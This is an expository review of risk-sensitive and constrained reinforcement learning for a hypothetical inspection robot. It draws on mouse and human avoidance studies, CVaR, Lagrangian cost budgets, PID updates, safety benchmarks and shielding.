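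The robot's hazards may not work like this. A slow pass will reveal a missing floor, but not whether the wheels would skid on polished tiles at full speed. If missing floors and skidding each account for half of the 1% hazard, slow passes alone can't bring the full-speed estimate below 0.5%. A robot that counted every slow pass as a full-speed one would reach an estimate of 0.2% after 400 passes and speed up while the real hazard was still at least 0.5%. The robot should estimate the two hazards separately. It could test for skidding by gradually increasing its speed on a floor it has already mapped, well away from any drop.

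### Two causes of the same timidity

A mouse may hold back because it expects harm or because it is less willing to risk harm. Shen and Dayan could not tell which, because a model in which every mouse had α = 1 and only the hazard priors differed fitted the behaviour as well as one in which α could also vary. A reviewer of their paper noted that it should in theory be possible to tell the two explanations apart, because experience weakens a prior while risk aversion persists.

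Two robots show why this may not happen in practice. Robot A starts with Beta(10, 990) and uses the ordinary 0.2% threshold. Robot B starts with Beta(1, 999), so its estimate is 0.1%, but it judges each doorway by the worst tenth of outcomes, which lowers its threshold to 0.02%. Neither will go through at full speed at first, so suppose both make slow passes until their estimates reach their thresholds. A's threshold is ten times B's, and its estimate stays exactly ten times B's as long as every pass is safe. Both robots speed up after 4,000 safe passes, so an observer couldn't distinguish them by their behavior.

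A single bump would distinguish the two robots, because A would then need about 4,500 safe passes and B about 9,000. The toy never harmed the mice, so their experience was like that of the robots before any bump. The model of the mice is more complicated, and this arithmetic doesn't prove that the lack of harm is why the two explanations fitted equally well. Still, an experiment in which the object sometimes startled the mice might have a better chance of distinguishing the two explanations.

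The two robots need different corrections. If the true hazard is 0.1%, enough safe passes will bring A's estimate below its threshold, but B will keep refusing to enter however much evidence it collects. A needs more evidence or a better prior, while B's owner has to decide whether being so strict about risk is worth losing access to those rooms. Raising A's threshold to 2% would make it start entering immediately, but it would also enter other doorways where thousands of passes had shown a 1.5% chance of a fall.

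In response to the reviewer, Shen and Dayan changed the abstract to call the brave mice only "potentially more risk neutral". The same reviewer found it unclear how the model relates to findings about the brain, whereas Akiti and colleagues' model is more clearly linked to them. Another reviewer thought that averaging behaviour into phases might not work in more complex environments.

The most serious objection was that the experiment is too simple to establish the mice's internal states. Many explanations could account for a mouse moving towards an object and away again, and nobody had shown that mouse brains carry out such complex calculations. The reviewer recommended presenting the model as a hypothesis and explaining how to test it. Shen and Dayan defended "brave" and "timid" as labels for hidden characteristics that link several aspects of behaviour. They also added a discussion of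 the limits of dividing approaches into two types, and removed a comparison with anxiety and depression from the abstract. The abstract still suggests that such models could help diagnose and treat anxiety disorders.

The defence of the labels is reasonable, but it doesn't answer the objection. A flexible model's good fit to 26 mice is weak evidence that mice plan this way. This matters less to an engineer, who can use the same calculation in a robot whether or not mice use it.

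### Separate settings for belief, risk and approach

Researchers have to infer a mouse's beliefs from its movements, but an engineer can design a robot to record its own estimates. The robot should record the estimated hazard, and the number of real passes behind it, separately from the threshold or CVaR fraction that determines how much risk it will accept. A third setting should determine whether the robot stays put, creeps or drives at full speed, with its own estimate of the possible harm. If robot A holds back, its operator can then see that its 1% estimate comes entirely from the prior. Safe passes should change the estimate but not the threshold, or the robot may accept larger risks after a lucky run.

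This is harder if one neural network turns camera images directly into wheel commands. Such a network may have no separate estimate or threshold to inspect, so its owner, like the researchers watching mice, would have to infer them from behavior. The owner could still test the robot at mock doorways with known hazards, including some that cause a harmless bump, since safe passes alone might not reveal why it holds back.

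Shen and Dayan suggest that a population may benefit from having both bold and cautious members, because the cautious ones can learn by watching the others. Robots can share their records directly, so none of them needs to be bold. Ten robots that each make 40 safe slow passes together make the 400 needed to bring the flexible prior down to 0.2%, if their wheels and sensors behave alike and they enter the same kind of doorway.

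## Making caution depend on uncertainty

Safe passes lower the robot's estimate of danger at a doorway. A controller can also give that estimate more weight when recent outcomes have been hard to predict, and less once they become predictable. Mahajan, Tong and colleagues (2024) built such a model in *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making*, tried it in simulated mazes and fitted it to the choices of people avoiding electric shocks.

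### Two learners and a weight

They call the model Pavlovian avoidance learning, and it has two learning systems. The instrumental system learns the value *Q*(*s*, *a*) of each action in each state, from a reward *R* that counts pain as negative. After every step it computes a prediction error δ, the difference between what happened and what it expected, and moves its estimate a fraction α of the way:

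$$\delta = R+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a),\qquad Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\alpha\,\delta$$

The fear system learns only about pain. Let *p* be the size of any negative reward, and zero otherwise. The system's prediction of the pain to come from a state is

$$V_p(s)\leftarrow V_p(s)+\alpha\left[p+\gamma V_p(s')-V_p(s)\right]$$

This prediction belongs to the state and not to any action, so it contains no information about whether withdrawing would help. It simply adds to the score of withdrawal, which makes it a Pavlovian bias. A weight ω between 0 and 1 mixes the two systems:

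$$\rho(s,a)=(1-\omega)\,Q(s,a)+\omega\,V_p(s)\,\mathbb{1}[a\text{ is a withdrawal}]$$

The last factor is 1 for withdrawals and 0 for other actions. The agent then chooses at random, with higher-scoring actions more likely.

To set ω, Mahajan and colleagues use a rule based on work by the psychologists John Pearce and Geoffrey Hall, in which surprising outcomes make an animal pay more attention to whatever preceded them. Each state keeps a running average Ω of the size of its prediction errors:

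$$\Omega\leftarrow(1-\alpha_\Omega\alpha)\,\Omega+\alpha_\Omega\alpha\,|\delta|,\qquad \omega=\min(\kappa\,\Omega,\,1)$$

In the main simulation, α was 0.1, α_Ω was 0.6 and κ was 6.5. With those settings, one surprise of size 1 raises ω from 0 to 0.39, and about 11 unsurprising visits then halve it. The sign of the error makes no difference, so an unexpectedly good outcome raises caution as much as an equally unexpected bad one.

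In the simulations, *Q*, *V*_p and Ω all start at zero. The agent therefore has no extra caution until something surprises it, and for the inspection robot the first surprise could be the fall. *Safe Learning in Humans and Machines* (Mahajan, 2025) describes animals' fear of new things as a pessimistic starting value. An engineer could do the same by starting *V*_p and Ω above zero in unfamiliar places.

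### Pain and steps in simulated mazes

The main maze has a goal with a reward of 1 in the corner opposite the start, and painful squares that each carry a penalty of 0.1. One move in ten goes sideways by accident. Mahajan and colleagues ran each agent for 1,000 episodes and added up its pain to measure safety and its steps to measure efficiency. They averaged the totals over ten runs.

| Weight on fear | Pain | Steps |
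|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | More than at 0.5 | Fewer than at 0.5 |
| 0.5 | Least of the three fixed weights | More than at 0.1 |
| 0.9 | High | High, because the agent lost track of the goal |
| Flexible | Almost as little as at 0.5 | Far fewer than at 0.5 or 0.9 |

The flexible weight fell as the agent learned and settled at 0.42. It could not fall to zero because the sideways moves kept producing surprises.

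The comparison favours the flexible agent because Mahajan and colleagues searched for the best α_Ω and κ in each maze but tested only three fixed weights here. They therefore claim only that some setting of α_Ω and κ eases the trade-off. An agent with its weight fixed at 0.42 would have shown how much of the benefit comes from changing the weight and how much from ending up at a good one.

Other simulations better support letting the weight change. When the goal moved to a different corner after 500 episodes, the flexible agent found it efficiently, while an agent with a fixed weight of 0.5 was slow to change its behavior. The best fixed weight also differed from maze to maze. In a T-shaped maze, a reward of 1 lay beyond a painful patch with a penalty of at least 0.5, and a reward of 0.1 lay on the other side of the maze. An agent without the fear system went to each reward about equally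 often. Agents with stronger fixed fear learned less about the larger reward.

The agent also needs to know which actions count as withdrawing. Mahajan and colleagues trained these actions beforehand in the same maze, with punishments but no rewards. One reviewer pointed out that an agent would have to run into a great deal of danger to learn this itself. Mahajan and colleagues replied that evolution has already given animals these responses, and that a version of the agent that learned to withdraw along the way had similar total pain and steps to the pretrained one. For the robot, an engineer could hand-code withdrawal as a command to reverse away from the edge.

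### Touching jellyfish in virtual reality

*Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making* also reports a virtual-reality experiment in which 28 people each completed 240 trials. On every trial, a jellyfish in one of four colours appeared, and the person either touched it or pulled their hand back. With one colour, touching avoided a shock 80% of the time and withdrawing only 20%. With another, those figures were reversed. For the first half of the trials, the other two colours gave a shock 50% of the time whatever the person did. After that, one became safer to touch and the other safer to withdraw from.

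People received 89 shocks on average, fewer than the 120 expected from guessing, so they learned the task. If fear depends on uncertainty, they should have withdrawn too often and too quickly, and this bias should have shrunk once all four colours became controllable. None of the direct measures showed this reliably. The tests for a bias towards withdrawal gave p = 0.0504 for choices and p = 0.088 for reaction times, and the tests for its decline gave p = 0.76 and p = 0.15. Overall, people touched the jellyfish more often than they withdrew.

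The evidence comes from a comparison in which Mahajan and colleagues scored each model by how well it should predict choices it was not fitted to, with lower scores better. Adding a constant preference for one action lowered the score by 242 points. Adding a fixed fear bias lowered it by only 12 more, and letting that bias vary with surprise lowered it by another 84. Models that also predicted reaction times ranked in the same order.

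This is reasonable evidence that the bias changed during the task, but weaker evidence that surprise changed it. Uncertainty only fell, so a bias that wore off with practice would have changed in a similar way, and none of the models included such a bias. Mahajan and colleagues acknowledge that a stricter test would also make some predictable colours unpredictable halfway through. If people's caution rose again, practice could not explain it. The task also offered no reward except avoiding shocks, so it did not test an approach-avoidance conflict.

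### A large enough reward

A reviewer's comments on the first version of *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision making* raised a more serious problem for engineers: the agent will accept death if the promised reward is large enough. The formula shows why. Suppose approaching has a learned value of 2, withdrawing has a learned value of zero, and the fear system adds a withdrawal bias of 3. The agent favours withdrawing when 3ω is greater than 2(1 − ω), or

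$$\omega>\frac{2}{2+3}=0.4$$

If the value of approaching rises to 200, ω must exceed 200/203, or about 0.985. The danger is the same in both cases.

A surprise-driven weight helps only for a while. At first, a reward of 200 produces large prediction errors, which push ω up to 1. Once the agent has learned to expect the reward, the errors shrink, ω falls and the agent approaches.

Even with ω at 1, the agent chooses partly at random. In the example, approach then scores 0 and withdrawal scores 3, but at the simulated agents' initial level of randomness, the agent would still approach about 5% of the time. A weighted fear signal can therefore make harm less likely, but it can't rule it out. The reviewer suggested dropping any option whose harm exceeds a fixed threshold, so that a larger reward could not lead the agent to accept more harm than that.

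In their first reply, the researchers argued that a separate fear system does protect against large rewards, "up to a point, of course", because rewards cannot overwrite what it has learned. This is true of the update for *V*_p, which contains no rewards, but harmless visits gradually reduce the fear. They agreed that dropping options could work better in some situations, particularly for an agent that plans ahead.

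The same reviewer suspected that a single system would behave similarly if it gave pain more weight. Mahajan and colleagues did not run the comparison, but in the final version they accept this possibility and no longer argue that the fear system is necessary. They suggest that the fear system may be how the brain gives pain more weight. An engineer has no such reason to build two systems, but a separate record of harm is still easier to inspect and cap.

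Another reviewer asked whether CVaR could produce the same caution without a fear system. Mahajan and colleagues replied that it could produce the same choices, but that it correctly solves the wrong problem, because it considers only the worst outcomes when the agent is trying to do well overall. They described the Pavlovian bias as keeping that overall goal but distorting the agent's actions. They also expect a reflex to be faster than a calculation about the worst outcomes, and to better explain slow approaches and quick withdrawals.

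Whether CVaR is the right objective depends on what the operator wants. It suits an operator who would give up some mapping to make the worst missions less bad, but it doesn't guarantee a hard limit on harm. If the robot maximises CVaR without a separate cap on harm, a large enough reward in some of the worst missions can still outweigh a fall in another.

### What surprise leaves out

Mahajan and colleagues note that their measure cannot distinguish between kinds of uncertainty. Suppose a flickering light makes the robot map either 0 or 2 square metres of a harmless room, at random. It learns to expect 1, so every visit produces an error of size 1. With κ at 6.5, this keeps the weight at its maximum of 1, and the learned values drop out of the formula. If the robot has no fear of the room, every action scores zero and it acts at random. If it once scraped a wall there, even the slight fear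 that remains makes it favour withdrawing.

Suppose that crossing a certain sill always does 5 points of damage and leads to a room worth 8. Once the robot has learned this, the outcome no longer surprises it, so ω falls to zero. Entering then scores 3, and the robot enters every time. With a fixed ω of 0.5, entering would score 1.5 and withdrawing 2.5, so the robot would withdraw. Entering every time is sensible if 5 points accurately reflects how bad the damage is, but not if the owner wanted to limit the damage.

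Fear also fades too quickly under this rule when hazards are rare. With the simulation's settings, about seven harmless visits halve the fear of a state if the states that follow are harmless too. If a hazard causes a fall once in 1,000 visits, both the fear and its weight will usually be close to zero when the fall happens.

One easy improvement is to compute Ω from errors about harm alone, as Mahajan and colleagues did for the jellyfish task, so that variable rewards don't raise caution. Another is to replace surprise with disagreement within an ensemble, which should fade with experience even where outcomes stay noisy. Neither change deals with a danger that the robot can predict perfectly, so the robot also needs a limit on the harm itself.

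Volatility means that the hazards themselves change over time, so the robot needs new information. If builders start taking up floors, its record of safe passes is out of date, and it should discount that record and inspect the doorways again. The operator should tell the robot when work begins, because if it waited for a surprise, it would discover the change by falling.

A robot lacks control when its actions make no difference to the harm. If ceiling tiles fall at random in one corridor, driving more slowly only keeps the robot under them for longer, so it should avoid the corridor or cross it quickly. On a wet floor, driving slowly can prevent a skid, even if the robot cannot predict which floors will be wet. A single weight that always favours withdrawal treats these situations alike. The jellyfish test could not separate lack of control from unpredictability, because the two uncontrollable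 colours were also the unpredictable ones. Mahajan and colleagues cite work by Ligneul and colleagues suggesting that control rather than predictability may determine how strongly Pavlovian biases affect people.

### When uncertainty attracts

Many learning algorithms use uncertainty for the opposite purpose. They add an exploration bonus to the reward, so that the agent seeks out what it doesn't know. In the general form that *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives, the agent receives

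$$r_{\text{total}}=r+\eta\,r_{\text{bonus}}$$

where η sets the strength of the bonus and can shrink over time. If an engineer adds a bonus of 5 for safely entering an unfamiliar room, the robot's threshold rises from 1/501, or about 0.2%, to 6/506, or about 1.2%. The robot now accepts almost six times as much danger in the places where its estimate is least reliable.

In *From Curiosity to Competence*, Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu (2025) simulated this conflict on a grid with fatal lava and slippery ice. One agent earned reward for information gain, the expected improvement in its model of the world. It discovered the most, but it kept returning to the ice to learn to predict it, and often slid into the lava and died. Another earned reward for empowerment, which is high where different actions reliably lead to different results. It stayed where it started and never died. An agent that earned the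 sum of both rewards made more discoveries per death. It avoided the ice, but only after stepping on it and learning that it could not control its movements there. The advantage of combining the rewards was smaller in agents that learned from images.

Bonuses can also reward noise as if it were worth learning. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration* warns that some bonuses do not shrink with experience when outcomes are noisy, and that a lasting bonus can pull the final policy away from the best one. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026), an agent can either inspect an alarm or keep a changing display running. A bonus for rarely seen observations eventually becomes larger for the display than for the alarm. If an agent becomes cautious when surprised, noise has the opposite effect and keeps it timid.

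*Automatic Risk Adaptation in Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Schubert, Rosenhahn and colleagues, 2021) increases an agent's caution using a novelty signal that others had used as an exploration bonus. One network learns to copy the output of another, fixed network on the states the agent visits, so its error is large in unfamiliar states. Dividing this error by its running average gives *u*, and the agent judges each action by its CVaR, the average over the worst fraction *e*^−*u* of outcomes. In a typical state, *u* is near 1 and the agent considers the worst 37% or so of outcomes. In a state three times as unfamiliar, it considers the worst 5%. Because of the division, *u* measures novelty only relative to what the agent has seen recently, so a robot that spends all day in strange buildings would treat them as ordinary.

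In simulated walking robots whose weight and grip changed between episodes, this method cut failures by up to a factor of seven compared with fixed fractions. On a four-legged robot, its final reward was at least 14% higher than with any fixed fraction, but on a hopping robot it only matched the best one. Schubert and colleagues also argue, from tests in a small simulated grid with lava and wind, that the best fraction changes unpredictably with the conditions. But they tested each fraction for only 100 episodes per condition, and chance alone could produce differences about as large as those they found. The walking robots are better evidence that the best fraction varies, since a cautious fraction did well on one and badly on the other. Wu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *DRL-ORA*, also adjust the risk level during learning, and report better results than with fixed levels or hand-designed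 schedules. *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a driving agent whose danger threshold falls as its predictions get worse.

A compromise is to reward the agent for staying near a chosen level of uncertainty. In *Escaping Offline Pessimism* (2026), an agent given a simple reward for being at that level stayed in one small part of the boundary between familiar and unfamiliar states. Adding a reward for moving along the boundary spread out its visits. Staying near a chosen level of uncertainty is useful if danger increases gradually with unfamiliarity, but less so if danger rises suddenly, as when a lift shaft is just beyond a familiar corridor.

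A bonus for exploring unfamiliar places suits an agent that can recover from its mistakes and use what it learns many times, such as a robot training in a simulator. If one mistake could destroy the agent, caution in those places is more suitable, but the agent then needs a safer way to learn about them, or it may never leave the places it already knows.

The inspection robot needs both a bonus and a penalty for uncertainty, but adding them into one score would be a mistake. If the same uncertainty signal adds a bonus of 3 and a penalty of 2, the robot just gets a bonus of 1. The engineer should apply them to different decisions. Uncertainty could add a bonus when the robot chooses which doorway to inspect from a safe distance, and reduce its speed when it goes through.

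## Keeping average harm within a budget

The inspection robot's engineer may also want to limit the total harm that a whole policy causes, however it behaves at any one doorway. The commonest method puts a price on cost and lets the training algorithm adjust that price until the policy meets the budget *d*. At any moment in training, the agent maximises

$$J_R(\pi)-\lambda\left(J_C(\pi)-d\right)$$

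Here *J*_R is the policy's expected total reward per episode and *J*_C its expected total cost. The Lagrange multiplier λ is the amount of reward the agent would give up to avoid one unit of cost. After each round of training, the algorithm measures the cost and updates the price with a step size η:

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\left(0,\ \lambda+\eta\,(J_C-d)\right)$$

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes λ as "a learned price of constraint violation". Because λ is learned, the operator chooses only the budget and doesn't have to guess how heavily to penalize a fall, as they would when setting the penalty by hand.

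Suppose the budget is 25, the step size is 0.05 and λ starts at 0.

| Round | Average cost per episode | Excess over the budget | New λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 35 | 1.75 |
| 2 | 40 | 15 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 20 | −5 | 2.25 |
| 4 | 25 | 0 | 2.25 |

The policy first complies in the third round. If each round were a single episode, the agent would have caused 100 units of cost before then, twice what the budget allows for two episodes. Real training uses more episodes per round. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) collected 20,000 steps per round, or 20 episodes of 1,000 steps, in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. At that rate, the first two rounds would cause 2,000 units of cost, 1,000 more than the budget allows.

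The step size largely determines how big this excess is. Unless λ hits zero on the way, it equals its starting value plus the step size times the sum of all the excesses so far. For λ to rise from 0 to 2.25 with a step size of 0.05, the excesses must add up to 45, as they do in the table (35 + 15 − 5). With a step size of 0.005, they would have to add up to 450.

Starting λ higher also reduces the harm, but *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), a widely used set of simulated safety tasks, warns that this may stop the agent from completing its task. The example code in SafePO's *Lagrangian Methods*, a guide to one software library, starts λ at 0.001, so harm is barely penalized at first. That is reasonable in a simulator, but not where the harm would be real, such as beside a lift shaft.

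If an engineer doubles the reward for each room halfway through training, the budget still permits the same policies, but the penalty λ needed to meet it also doubles. In the example, λ would have to rise from 2.25 to 4.5, which takes another 45 units of harm above the budget. Until then, the robot takes more risk for the larger reward, much as Miller's rat does when it is hungrier.

### Overshoot and oscillation

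Since λ adds up past excesses over the budget, it is still low when harm peaks and stays high for a while after harm falls. A larger step size shortens the delay but makes λ overshoot.

Some oscillation comes from the task itself. Suppose a bold policy earns a reward of 100 and causes 40 units of harm, while a cautious one earns 40 and causes 10. The two are equally good at λ = 2. When λ is below 2, the agent chooses the bold policy, and the harm it causes pushes λ up. When λ is above 2, the agent chooses the cautious policy, and λ falls again. Harm may average 25 units over training even though neither policy causes 25, so an engineer who stops training at an arbitrary moment could end up with the policy that causes 40.

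*Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a similar jump in λ itself. For a fixed policy, the exact solution for λ is zero if average harm is under budget and the maximum allowed value if it is over. The paper adds a term that makes the change gradual.

Two earlier methods tried to reduce violations during training. In 2017 Achiam and colleagues introduced constrained policy optimisation, which restricts each change to the policy instead of relying on a penalty. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) calls it the first general-purpose algorithm to guarantee that each update is safe. The guarantee helped little in a simulated driving task reported in *Saute RL* (2022), where the method's average cost during training was 16.75, compared with 19.88 for an agent with no constraint.

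*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) keeps the penalty weight λ but sets it with a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller, which is standard in industry. The ordinary update is the integral part. The proportional part responds to the current excess, and the derivative part to how fast the excess is changing. If λ in the example also included 0.02 for each unit of current excess, it would be higher than before while the policy was over budget and lower as soon as it was under. Its values after the first three rounds would be 2.45, 2.8 and 2.15, instead of 1.75, 2.5 and 2.25.

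### What the benchmarks show

Spoor and colleagues compared the ordinary update, a PID update and a fixed λ on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with two budgets for each task and ten runs for each combination. They chose the fixed λ for each budget from a sweep of 25 values between 0.1 and 10. Reward and cost changed greatly over that range, and the best λ depended on both the task and the budget.

None of the three methods was consistently best. The final cost, averaged over the ten runs, exceeded the budget in 4 of the 16 combinations with the ordinary update and in 7 with each of the other two methods. The ordinary update never exceeded the budget by more than about 11%. The same budgets can work differently in different tasks, as Circle and Goal show. In Circle, a simulated robot drives in a circle without leaving a permitted strip, and in Goal it drives to a series of targets while avoiding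 hazards.

| Task and budget | Ordinary update: reward | Ordinary update: cost | PID: reward | PID: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle, 25 | 41.8 | 19.9 | 46.1 | 23.4 |
| Circle, 10 | 42.4 | 9.6 | 41.3 | 4.1 |
| Goal, 25 | 22.8 | 25.5 | 24.7 | 30.8 |
| Goal, 10 | 6.6 | 9.1 | 22.3 | 27.5 |

With the ordinary update, lowering the budget from 25 to 10 had no real effect on the reward in Circle but reduced it by 71% in Goal. An operator can't tell from the number alone how restrictive a budget will be, so it is worth training at several before choosing one.

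The PID update had a cost of 27.5 against a budget of 10, possibly because it was too slow for this task. Spoor and colleagues tested only one PID setting, with no derivative part and a very small integral part. At that setting, an excess of 17 in each of the 1,750 rounds would raise λ by only about 3.

Some runs can also go far over budget even when the average is within it. On a running robot with a budget of 400, the fixed λ gave an average cost of 284, but the standard deviation across runs was 428. Spoor and colleagues ask whether engineers should train with a stricter budget than they need, so that any given run is more likely to comply.

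Those costs come from the last 5% of training. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured cost throughout training on two driving tasks from the same family. With PPO, a common learning algorithm, and the ordinary update, the agent was over budget for 68% of training on one task and 81% on the other. PID reduced these figures to 62% and 72%.

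Their own method reduced it to 42% and 47%. It estimates how much the cost is drifting for reasons other than λ and corrects for that. It also starts with a temporary budget equal to the agent's current cost, then gradually tightens it to the real one. In one comparison on the second task, violations took up 33% of training with the full method and 65% without the gradual tightening, so much of the benefit comes from that step. A robot that can survive its mistakes might well learn better this way, but the inspection robot can't survive the real falls that the looser early budget would allow.

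### Budgets for the worst cases

*Saute RL* also reports how the costs were spread across training episodes in the driving task.

| Method | Average cost | Level that 1% of episodes exceeded |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 19.9 | 68 |
| PID | 13.7 | 83 |
| CVaR constraint | 1.0 | 39 |

The PID method had a lower average cost than the unconstrained agent, but its worst episodes were worse. If an operator wants to limit the worst episodes, the budget should apply to them. With CVaR, this is possible because the average over the worst fraction β of costs *C* has a convenient form:

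$$\text{CVaR}_\beta(C)=\min_t\left\{t+\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\max(C-t,\,0)\right]\right\}$$

The extra variable *t* marks where the worst cases begin, and the formula multiplies any cost beyond it by 1/β. For the robot that falls in one run out of 100, the best *t* over the worst 10% of runs is 0, which gives 10 × 0.01 × 100 = 10, as before. For the robot that scrapes a door frame in every run, the best *t* is 1 and the result is 1. A CVaR budget of 5 would rule out the first robot and allow the second.

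*Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues, 2025) builds a training method on this formula. Optimised certainty equivalents are a family of risk measures, including CVaR, that all use an extra variable like *t*. Once *t* is fixed, the problem becomes an ordinary budgeted one with a modified cost, so existing algorithms can solve it. The method then adjusts *t* and λ together between rounds. It is slow because each adjustment requires a nearly optimal policy. The step sizes for both variables also need tuning.

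However, Lee and colleagues measure the tail over individual steps, not whole episodes, which makes a large difference for rare disasters. If each run lasts 1,000 steps, the scraper has a cost of 1 at one step in 1,000, and the faller has a cost of 100 at one step in 100,000. Ignoring discounting, the worst 10% of steps average 0.01 for both. The measure differs between them only if β is below 0.1%. An engineer who reuses a fraction chosen for whole missions could get no extra protection against falls.

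In four Safety-Gymnasium navigation tasks, the constrained agents had zero cost over their last ten episodes, while unconstrained agents had average costs between 38 and 207. The constrained agents earned less reward in three of the four tasks, with reward falling from 24.3 to 2.6 in the button-pressing task. Ten harmless episodes are far too few to rule out rare harm. The comparison with unconstrained agents also does not show how much of the improvement came from limiting the tail instead of the average.

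### What "zero violation" assumes

Some recent algorithms guarantee that the agent stays within its budget even while learning. In *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Shu and colleagues (2026) describe one for agents that pursue several goals at once, such as speed and low energy use. It uses optimistic estimates of reward, to encourage exploration, and pessimistic estimates of harm. They prove that, with high probability, every policy it tries stays within the budget.

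The proof assumes that there are finitely many states and actions, and that the learner is given a policy whose expected harm is strictly below the budget, along with the value of that harm. If the learner is given only the policy, it can estimate the harm cautiously and still avoid violations. If it is given neither, it has to find a safe policy by trial, and the guarantee weakens to a limit on total violation that does not grow with the number of episodes.

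The inspection robot has a suitable starting policy, which is to stay in the corridor. The assumption of a finite number of states is harder to meet, because the robot's camera can produce an enormous number of different images. An engineer could divide the building into a grid of squares, but then a safe doorway and an open shaft might count as the same state.

Harm can still occur with "zero violation," because the limit applies to each policy's expected harm. If the limit is an average of one fall per 100 missions, a robot could fall about ten times in 1,000 missions even if every policy it used stayed within the limit.

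### Robots that follow instructions

Vision-language-action models turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. *SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used constrained learning to train one for long tasks in simulated indoor scenes, where a mobile robot finds and fetches objects. The training scenes deliberately include situations that tend to provoke unsafe behaviour, which the project page lists as corners, blind spots, fragile collections of objects, critical points and dangerous equipment. SafeVLA reduced the total cost of safety violations by 83.58% and raised task success by 3.85% compared with the previous best method.

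Tayal and Nambi (*ShieldVLA*, 2026) retrained SafeVLA alongside their own method. They counted an episode as a success only if the robot reached its goal without any violation, so their success rates are not comparable with SafeVLA's original ones.

| Simulated task | No constraint: success, cost | SafeVLA: success, cost | ShieldVLA: success, cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor navigation | 45%, 13.2 | 59%, 1.8 | 68%, 1.4 |
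| Fetching objects | 15%, 14.1 | 34%, 9.0 | 49%, 5.5 |
| Small wheeled robot | 30%, 22.2 | 34%, 14.6 | 54%, 6.9 |
| Robot arm | 10%, 45.0 | 34%, 13.4 | 45%, 3.5 |

SafeVLA cut the cost by 86% in navigation but only 36% in fetching, so its main reported reduction may not apply to other tasks. Even the better method completed fewer than half of the fetching episodes without a violation.

ShieldVLA trains a safety critic to judge whether the robot can still stay safe from its current position. Training optimizes only for reward where it can, and only for getting back to safety where it can't. When Tayal and Nambi used the same critic in an ordinary weighted penalty on the wheeled robot, the safety cost was 7.8 and the success rate was 33%. The better critic therefore seems to explain most of the drop in safety cost from SafeVLA's 14.6, while separating reward from recovery explains most of the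 rise in success.

The critic learned from another model's scores for camera images, which rated things such as how close the nearest obstacle was and how much room the robot had to manoeuvre. When the critic learned from a plain record of collisions instead, the wheeled robot had a lower cost of 2.8 but succeeded only 31% of the time. Tayal and Nambi acknowledge that the method needs enough experience close to danger, which is hard to get when unsafe events are very rare. They have not yet tested it on physical robots.

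A low harm score in these tests may only mean that the episode ended before the robot reached its goal, as *A Safe Action Is Not Enough* (2026) points out. *SafeDojo* (2026) lets the model practise in a learned video simulation that predicts collisions. This protects the real robot during training, as long as the simulation has learned to represent falls.

### How λ differs from anxiety

Both λ and anxiety make an agent more cautious after it has been harmed. A rat that gets a shock at one end of an alley becomes cautious about that end, whereas λ applies to an agent's whole policy. If the inspection robot keeps scraping one narrow doorway during training, λ rises and the robot also becomes more reluctant to squeeze past chairs in another room. It does not become more reluctant to cross an empty hall, because raising λ has no effect where the robot predicts no harm. The robot is more cautious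 in some places than others because it predicts more harm there, and λ determines how much those predictions count.

λ also responds only to recorded cost. A near miss leaves it unchanged unless the engineer has given near misses a cost. People in Bach and colleagues' token-collecting game became more cautious as they had more to lose, before anything bad had happened. And when the cost is below the budget, λ falls, which encourages the robot to use up the rest of its allowance. No rat in a conflict test has an allowance of shocks to use up.

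The largest difference is timing. An animal can become cautious within seconds in an unfamiliar place, whereas λ normally changes between rounds of training and is fixed once training ends. When Tayal and Nambi changed the colours and lighting in the wheeled robot's surroundings, SafeVLA's cost rose from 14.6 to 22.7 and ShieldVLA's rose from 6.9 to 10.7. They note that SafeVLA's multiplier could not adjust to the new conditions, and suggest that ShieldVLA coped better because its critic becomes more conservative when images are unclear. But the critic is not used after training, so the advantage must come from what the policy had already learned.

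*EigenSafe* (2025) says that the multiplier should in theory depend on the state and action, but uses a single number because that worked well enough. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a network of multipliers for limits that apply in each state.

In *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the multiplier keeps changing after deployment. On navigation and running tasks, it peaked within the first three episodes, at between a quarter and a half of its maximum, and then slowly declined. This looks like the pattern in the model of mice with a strange toy, where the predicted threat rises over the first few visits before it falls. But the simulated mouse becomes more cautious without being harmed, while a multiplier rises only after the agent exceeds its budget.

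## Limiting risk at each step or deployment

The inspection robot may not survive its first fall, so its engineer also needs rules that apply before it moves. Some rules check each action the policy proposes, and others check a new policy before the robot uses it. These rules give stronger guarantees than a budget on average cost, but each requires the engineer to know or assume something, such as an accurate model of the building or a policy that is already safe.

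### Shields

A shield is a filter between the policy and the motors. The policy proposes an action, and the shield either passes it on or substitutes a permitted one. The shield needs a model that gives the probability of each outcome of each action, but it works with any policy, whatever the training method.

The classical shield, described by Alshiekh and colleagues in 2018, blocks every action that could lead to disaster, however small the chance. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) explain in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that this gives two guarantees: an agent that starts in a safe state never reaches a bad one, and the shield never interferes with a policy that was already completely safe. But almost every doorway carries some chance of a drop, so the inspection robot would never leave the corridor.

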